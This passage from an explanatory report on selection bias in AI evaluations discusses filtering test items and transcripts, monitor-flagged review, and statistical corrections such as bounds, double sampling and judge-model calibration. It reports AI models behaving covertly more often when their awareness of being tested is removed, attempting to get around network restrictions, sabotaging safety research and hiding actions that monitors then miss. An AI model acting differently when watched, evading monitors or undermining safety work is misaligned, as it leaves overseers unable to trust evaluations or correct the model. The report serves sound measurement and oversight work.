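Dropping the turns in which the model mentions being tested would remove only about 4% of the turns with clear internal signs of test awareness. The internal measure has errors, but the gap is too large to assume that the model did not recognize a test whenever it didn't mention one. Anthropic also says in its report on Claude Mythos 5 that such awareness is significant and not always put into words.

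*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Apollo Research and OpenAI changed a model's reasoning instead of dropping runs. When they removed the model's remarks about being tested, it acted covertly more often. This is better evidence that awareness suppresses misbehavior in that model than a comparison of aware and unaware transcripts, because those transcripts may also differ in their scenarios.

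Anthropic went further with Claude Haiku 4.5 and withheld full results for the suite built on three scenarios, because the model often wrote that it was in a test. The company did say that the model behaved almost perfectly, apart from a handful of edge cases. It reasoned that good results offer little assurance when a model can recognize the test, though bad results would still have been worrying. This reasoning is sensible, but readers can't calculate a failure rate without the full results. In the main audit of the same model, Anthropic kept and reported the 9% of transcripts that still showed clear written awareness of being tested despite its check on messages.

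Other exclusions are based on coherence. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses a judge model to score each answer for coherence, and excludes low-scoring answers, including refusals, when calculating the misalignment rate. If a model gives 20 harmful answers, 60 good ones and 20 refusals, dropping the refusals raises the rate from 20% to 25%. This makes sense for a study of coherent answers, but the rate leaves out any harmful answers that were incoherent, which a user would still have received.

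### Tests built from real sessions

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by starting from a recorded session, but only one they are allowed to use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has models continue public, harmless coding sessions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes audits that start from coding sessions by the company's own staff. Souly and colleagues based their picture of real use on coding sessions by their institute's staff.

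These limits are reasonable because private sessions may contain trade secrets or medical details, and their users may never have agreed to such use. But people who publish their sessions, or who work at an AI company or a government institute, are not typical users. They may write clearer instructions than most, which would make failures look too rare. They may also give a model harder tasks and more freedom, which would make failures look too common. There seems to be no published measurement of either effect.

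Even a modest difference in failure rate between included and excluded sessions would distort the estimate. If an evaluator is allowed to use 30% of sessions, and the failure rate is 0.02% in those and 0.1% in the rest, the true rate is 0.076%, almost four times the measured one.

Some audits select sessions in which failures should be more common than in ordinary use. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic included scenarios that continued real sessions in which a model had acted recklessly or destructively. It also added 23 that an automated screen had picked as especially good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. This selection helps evaluators find problems, but it makes comparisons between models less reliable. If an older model's failures determined which sessions went into the test, that model will tend to look worse than a new one that is equally safe. Anthropic says any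 bias is most likely to appear in its measure of reckless tool use.

Continuing a real session makes an audit measurably more realistic. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate how likely transcripts were to be artificial, the model easily distinguished fully simulated conversations from 89 real sessions but had more trouble with audits that continued a real session.

### Reading only the transcripts that a monitor flags

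No team can read every transcript, so developers often use a monitor, a program that flags suspicious transcripts for people to check. Suppose 50 of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious failure, and the monitor flags 200, including 30 of the 50. Reviewers read the 200 and confirm the 30. The monitor caught every failure they know about, so its detection rate looks like 100%, but it is actually 60%. The measured failure rate is 0.03%, while the true rate is 0.05%. This is verification bias, as in the earlier blood-test example.

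Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts may not reveal the error. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of the 20 missed failures about 82% of the time. Even if the sample contains no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 300 failures among the unflagged transcripts. The monitor's detection rate could then be as low as 9%.

Reviewing flagged transcripts is an efficient way to find failures, but it is much weaker evidence that failures are rare. When staff tried out Claude Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary programming, Anthropic ran a monitor on about 10% of the model's actions and analyzed the ones the monitor flagged. It found that security-sensitive actions were very rare and that, in the cases it caught, the model did not try to hide them. But a monitor is less likely to catch an action that a model has hidden, so the flagged cases can't show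 how often models hide their actions.

Anthropic monitored most internal use of Claude Opus 4.8 and found attempts to get around a network restriction in under 0.01% of responses. If the flags were correct, the true rate is at least as high as the flagged rate, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. No one seems to have published how many failures such monitors miss in real use.

Souly and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tested whether models would sabotage safety research. A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a small share. People read some of the flagged transcripts and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms, mostly because the tested model had given reasonable grounds for doing less than it could. The study therefore confirmed no sabotage by any of its four models. The rule of three would give an upper limit on the sabotage rate from that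 result only if the grader had missed nothing. Souly and colleagues found the grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to try it on.

To review Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior during training, Anthropic read transcripts that a monitor had flagged and a small sample of the others. It found no clear examples of unprompted deception in either group, but it did not report the sample's size, so readers can't calculate how many failures the monitor could have missed.

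## How to correct for a filter or limit its effect

Readers often can't tell how much a filter changed a score because the evaluator left out one number, such as how many unflagged transcripts people read. Publishing the number of items each filter removed takes very little effort and requires no assumptions about those items. Evaluators can go further by collecting results on some of the removed items or by making assumptions about them, though those assumptions may be wrong.

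### State the target and count what each screen removes

An evaluator first has to write down the estimand, the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate, ideally before choosing the filter. For the company, this might be "the share of all questions typed into the assistant in June for which an expert would accept its first answer, counting a missing answer as wrong". This definition specifies the population, the standard of success and how to count missing answers. Comparing it with the 180 questions in the company's test shows that the test doesn't measure this share directly.

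The choice between benchmark and generalized accuracy affects what an evaluator may conclude. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second, which has a wider margin of error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) narrow that margin in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by modeling question difficulty, which requires more assumptions. But generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it doesn't measure performance on the kinds of question that a filter removed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells evaluators to specify what an evaluation covers and acknowledge what it leaves out.

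Medical journals ask for more through CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomized trials that first appeared in 1996. It requires a diagram showing how many people took part at each stage, from enrollment to analysis. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also requires the reasons for exclusions after randomization, a definition of who counts in each analysis, and an account of how investigators handled missing data. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, this is because people excluded after allocation are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the trial. For AI-based screening for bowel cancer, *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* (2026) recommends a similar checklist and diagram for diagnostic tests.

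There is some evidence that such rules work. A review covering 16,604 trials found that reports in journals endorsing CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 checklist items than reports in other journals. Hopewell and colleagues caution that this can't prove endorsement was the cause. Stricter journals may be more likely to endorse a guideline.

The company would report how many questions it started with (1,000), how many each of its four screens removed, and how many it put to the assistant (180). It would also report how many responses were cut off or unreadable, and whether it marked those wrong. These counts don't correct the score, but they let readers work out how wrong it could be.

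### The range that the kept items allow

Suppose a filter keeps 800 of 1,000 questions, and a system gets 720 of the 800, or 90%, right. Nobody has tested it on the other 200. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 72% if it would get every dropped question wrong, and 92% if it would get every one right. In symbols,

$$\pi\,\text{acc}_{\text{kept}} \;\le\; \text{acc}_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \pi\,\text{acc}_{\text{kept}} + (1-\pi)$$

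The range is always as wide as the share of items dropped, here 20 points. Economists call its ends Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who began the formal study of them in 1989. Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that three statisticians suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954. One of them, William Cochran, later downplayed the idea because the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

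Cochran's objection applies to the company. It kept only 18% of its questions, so its bounds are 82 points apart and nearly useless. But that width reflects how much the company doesn't know, and narrowing it would take more data or an assumption. When a filter removes only 3% of items, the bounds are 3 points apart and may be enough.

The evaluator can also bound calibration error. If the system's average confidence across all 1,000 questions is 88%, it is between 4 points underconfident and 16 points overconfident. Calculating this range requires the system's responses to the dropped questions, but not the correct answers.

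The bounds don't account for sampling error, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats as a separate problem. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of users' questions, the evaluator has to widen the range at both ends, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 93%. Testing ten times as many questions would reduce this widening but not the 20-point gap between the bounds.

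Assumptions can narrow the range. If the dropped questions are multiple-choice with four options, the system should get at least a quarter of them right by guessing, which raises the lower bound to 77%. If the system also does no better on dropped questions than on kept ones, the upper bound falls to 90%. The second assumption is plausible when annotators disagreed about the dropped questions, but wrong when the builders dropped questions that models found easy. Stronger assumptions narrow the range further but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

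An evaluator can use the bounds to find each system's possible ranks. Suppose three systems have ranges of 72–92%, 60–80% and 38–58%. The third is certainly last, but the first two ranges overlap, so either system could rank first. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested this method in 1,000 simulations, and each system's possible ranks always included its true rank. Ranking the systems by the midpoints of their ranges never gave the right order.

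### Two assumptions about the same suspect questions

Sometimes an evaluator doubts whether certain items are sound and can score the system under more than one assumption about them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, did this for a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They tested it on past events, so its news searches sometimes returned articles that gave away the outcome. A language model flagged searches that seemed to do so. These are the Brier scores, for which lower is better:

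| Treatment of flagged material | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.1159 |
| Remove whatever the model flagged | 0.1161 |
| Assume a 50% forecast for questions with at least five flags | 0.1166 |

The three scores are so close that the decision about flagged material hardly affects the result. The last row is milder than a Manski bound, which would assume that the system got each of those questions completely wrong. But a 50% forecast is a reasonable floor, because the worry is that the system had no real skill on those questions, and a forecaster with no knowledge can always say 50%.

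Both checks depend on the model's flags, so neither adjusts for leaks that the model missed. People examined 502 searches and found that the model had flagged 81, of which only 16 were real leaks, and had missed nine other leaks. Alur and colleagues also tested the system on events that had not yet happened, where leaks are impossible. The system did slightly better than the market price on these events, though the test had only 64 questions.

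### Testing a random sample of the dropped items

The most useful remedy is usually to draw dropped items at random, run the system on them and have people score the results. In the example, suppose the evaluator tests 100 of the 200 dropped questions and the system gets 60 right. Its estimated accuracy on the full set is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%. With n for the number of kept items scored and m for the number of dropped ones, the standard error is

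$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\pi^2\,\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{a_d(1-a_d)}{m}}$$

where a_k and a_d are the accuracies on kept and dropped items. The two terms are 0.64 × 0.09/800 and 0.04 × 0.24/100, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. (Allowing for error in the retention rate adds less than 0.1.) Here is what the evaluator would know after testing different numbers of dropped questions, if the system got 60% right each time:

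| Dropped questions tested | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|
| None | somewhere from 72% to 92% |
| 25 | 84%, give or take 4.2 points |
| 100 | 84%, give or take 2.5 points |
| 200 | 84%, give or take 2.1 points |

The first 25 labels are enough to show that the reported 90% is too high, because the upper end of the interval is about 88%.

Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this method in 1946 for people who don't return a mail questionnaire (*The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, excerpt reprinted in 2004). *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey that only 27% of people answered in one state and 39% in another. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 non-respondents and used payments and a shorter questionnaire to get replies from over 90% of them. In the state with the lower response rate, bounds based on the first round alone would have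 been 73 percentage points apart. After the second round, the people still missing could account for only about 7 points.

That survey also shows how the method can fail. If experts can't score 15 of the 100 sampled questions, leaving them out filters the data again. The evaluator can instead put bounds on only the unscored part, which makes the final range 3 points wide (15% of the 20% dropped). If some of these questions have no answer, the evaluator can count abstention as correct. The method also works only if the builders kept the dropped items, and many don't.

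Sorting items into groups before sampling can reduce the error from a given number of labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when each group's share of the labels matched its share of the answers. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. This method works even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated, because the confidence is used only to group the answers. But taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because the largest groups then got too few labels.

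### A model's labels and a human check

A language model can score every answer, including answers to dropped questions, far more cheaply than people can. Kawano and colleagues had a small OpenAI model predict users' ratings of 68,371 responses for about six dollars. A model's scores contain errors, so the evaluator has people check a random sample and corrects the model's average score by the average difference between its scores and theirs on that sample. Prediction-powered inference is based on this correction, and the International Network lists it among ways to make a model's grading more reliable.

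Suppose a judge model marks 88% of a system's 1,000 answers right. People then check a random sample of 100 answers, drawn from both kept and dropped questions. They reject seven answers the judge marked right and accept two it marked wrong, a net difference of 5 in 100, so the corrected estimate is 83%. Its standard error is about 3.0 points, compared with about 3.8 for an estimate from the 100 human labels alone. Matching the smaller error without the judge would take roughly 60 more human labels.

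If the people and the judge had disagreed on 20 answers with the same net difference, the standard error would have been 4.4 points, and the evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge. Newer versions of the method give a poor judge less weight. But Choi and colleagues point out that finding the right weight takes human labels, and the weight is uncertain when there are few of them.

The evaluator doesn't have to check every kind of answer at the same rate. The general formula is

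$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - J_i)\right]$$

where J is the judge's score for an answer, Y is the human score, R is 1 if a person checked that answer and 0 otherwise, and φ is the chance that a person would check it. If people check a tenth of some group of answers, each difference they find there counts ten times. Ameur and colleagues prove that a closely related estimate is unbiased even if the judge's scores are useless, provided that the evaluator knows φ for every answer and it is never zero. A check confined to kept items breaks that condition, because dropped items then have no chance of a check.

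Many evaluators measure a judge's error rates once and apply them everywhere. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which one judge recognized 84% of an AI agent's successes when the agent took few steps, but only 18% when it took many. They simulated four agents that differed in this way. Applying one set of error rates to all four left errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random human checks kept the average error below 0.3 points. A judge calibrated on the clear questions that remain after filtering could fail in the same way on the contested ones.

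The human check has to include answers the judge marked right as well as those it marked wrong. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows why, using 35,618 job postings that a language model had labeled as remote or not. Nearly all the postings it marked as remote were remote, so the usual check of flagged postings would have found it very accurate. Yet it missed 55% of remote jobs, mostly better-paid ones, which made the pay advantage of remote work look nearly 40% too small. Finding such misses takes a lot of reading because they are scattered through the much larger group of unflagged postings. In Farahat's audit, a single posting in the sample could represent 300. Farahat also recommends hiding the outcome from the people who read the postings. For an AI evaluation, that would mean hiding which model wrote an answer and whether the filter dropped the question.

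Evaluators should also decide in advance how many answers to check. When Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluator who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every answer, the interval contained the true value at every step in only 53.5% of runs. An evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks decisive can therefore be wrong far more often than 5% of the time. Ameur and colleagues also give an interval that stays valid when recalculated after every answer, but it is wider.

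### Reporting each level separately

An evaluator can report accuracy at each level of annotator agreement, or separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, instead of one corrected average. Readers can then weight these results by their own mix of questions. In the earlier example, a system was right on 90% of agreed questions and 60% of contested ones. A user whose questions are 10% contested can expect 87% accuracy, and one whose questions are 70% contested can expect 69%.

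This method requires results on contested items, so it can't correct a test that left them out. The evaluator also has to report how many people labeled each item. The method assumes that the system does as well on the reader's contested questions as on the test's, which is doubtful if, for example, the test's are about offensive language and the reader's are about medicine.

The rarest levels of annotator agreement may need extra items. Of the 1,173 tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues studied, only 113 split the annotators three to two, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 19 of them. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) avoids this problem in ChaosNLI, where every item has 100 human labels. It divides the items into thirds by how much people disagreed and samples about equally from each. Since the thirds are the same size, the overall average needs no adjustment.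 If the groups differed in size, an evaluator who sampled equally from each would have to weight the results by group size.

### Weighting the kept items

If nobody can test the dropped items, an evaluator can give more weight to kept items that resemble them. Each kept item counts in inverse proportion to the chance that the filter would keep an item like it:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{all}} \approx \frac{\sum_{\text{kept}} Y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{\text{kept}} 1/\pi_i}$$

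Here π_i is that chance. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of science and health questions, and the filter removes far more of the health ones:

| Topic | Questions | Kept | Accuracy on kept questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 500 | 450 | 92% | 1.11 |
| Health | 500 | 150 | 70% | 3.33 |

The raw average over the 600 kept questions is 86.5%, and the average weighted by topic is 81%. The weighted estimate is correct if the system is as accurate on the dropped questions as on the kept ones about the same topic. But if annotators dropped the health questions they disagreed on, and the system gets only half of those right, its true accuracy is 74%, and weighting has corrected less than half of the error.

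Manski argues that assumptions of this kind are rarely credible unless chance decided which data went missing. Some filters, such as SMART filtering, do use chance. SMART removes a random 90% of the questions that its reference models all find easy, so counting each remaining easy question ten times would restore their share of the test. Benchmark builders could do something similar with little extra work by keeping a random few percent of the items that fail any screen and marking them in the final set.

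Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example above, the 600 weighted questions are about as informative as 450 unweighted ones. If the filter had kept only 2% of health questions, each would have counted 50 times, and a few lucky answers could have changed the result.

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being kept. The company's third screen removed every question that an earlier model had answered correctly, so no kept question can stand in for those. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) estimates how a new decision rule would perform from records of an old one. It weights the cases that the old rule could have produced and uses worst-case bounds for the rest. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) does much the same for a conference that is considering different reviewers for its papers. Where it has no usable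 outcome, it fills in first the lowest and then the highest score that the review form allows.

### Modeling the filter itself

Heckman's method, described in the second section, tries to correct for unrecorded influences on both the filter and the score, but it assumes more than any of the other remedies. In the earlier example, where reviewers passed 60% of questions, the bias was zero if the unrecorded influences were uncorrelated, 3.9 points if their correlation was 0.3, and 7.7 points if it was 0.6. It is hard to tell from the kept scores which correlation is right. Without a factor that affects the filter but not the score, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that both influences follow a normal distribution.

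Farahat describes a similar recent correction for cases where people misreport whether they received a treatment. This correction needs the same two assumptions. Farahat prefers to audit a sample because an audit needs no model of the errors.

Builders who want to use Heckman's method can assign questions to reviewers at random and record who reviewed each one. Some reviewers will be stricter than others, which affects a question's chance of passing but not how hard it is for the system. But testing a few dozen rejected questions would usually be easier and more convincing.

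### When the filter can stay

A filter needs no correction if the deployed system will only receive items that pass the same filter. For example, if a company sends every medical question to its staff and lets the assistant answer the rest, a test of the assistant doesn't need medical questions. Similarly, a test can exclude answers below a confidence threshold if the product also withholds them.

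Many filters can't be applied to users' questions in a product because they use information that nobody has when a question arrives. Users' questions don't come with annotators' votes or a known answer, so a product can't accept only the ones on which annotators would agree. It could use a program that predicts agreement, but that is a different filter with its own mistakes.

An evaluator can check the claim by drawing a random sample of real questions after launch and noting which ones the product's filter lets through. Using the figures above, if the test excluded contested questions but they make up 5% of what the assistant answers, its accuracy is 88.5% rather than 90%. The evaluator should also report how many questions the filter blocks, since the people who asked them still need help.

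A filter may also be harmless if the evaluator only wants to know which system is better. Suppose system A leads system B by 6 points on the 80% of questions that a filter keeps. By the rule in the second section, B would need a lead of more than 24 points on the dropped questions to be ahead overall. The evaluator runs both systems on 100 dropped questions and finds that B leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Even the top of that range, 13 points, is well below 24, so the filter probably hasn't reversed the ranking. The evaluator still has to check that A's 6-point lead on the kept questions isn't due to chance.

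### What a correction costs

If a filter removes only 1% of items, publishing the number removed is enough for most purposes. As the share removed grows, labeling dropped items quickly becomes more useful than labeling kept ones. In the example with 800 kept and 200 dropped questions, labeling 100 dropped questions narrows the range from 20 points to 5, while labeling another 100 kept questions would leave it at 20.

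An evaluator with a fixed number of labels gets the most precise accuracy estimate by dividing them between kept and dropped questions in proportion to each group's share of the pool times the standard deviation of its scores. If accuracy is 90% on kept questions and 60% on dropped ones, the dropped questions should get 29% of the labels, although they make up 20% of the pool. Dropped questions may cost more to score because they are often the ones that needed an expert. If each costs four times as much as a kept one, the evaluator should halve the ratio of dropped to kept questions labeled.

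Whether a judge model saves money depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models, with one judging the other's answers to MMLU-Pro, and corrected for the judge's measured error rates. This needed fewer human labels than having people check the answers directly in only six pairs, and it never did on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but the correction would have taken about four times as many human labels as a direct check. In the six favorable pairs, the judge saved money only if the price of a human label was above a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pair. These figures apply to correcting by error rates, and the method of checking differences on a random sample may do better. They also leave out the cost of finding enough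 right and wrong answers to measure those rates, so the true savings would be smaller.

Rare failures take larger samples to detect. In the previous section's example, a developer dropped 500 of 10,000 prompts and measured a failure rate of 0.021% on the rest. If the developer tested 100 of the dropped prompts and found four failures, the estimated rate for the full pool would be about 0.22%, with a range from roughly 0.08% to 0.5%, which is enough to show that the first figure was far too low. If the developer found no failures in the 100, the failure rate on the dropped prompts could still be as high as 3%. The overall rate would then be about 0.17%, eight times the measured rate. With only 500 dropped prompts, the developer should run them all.
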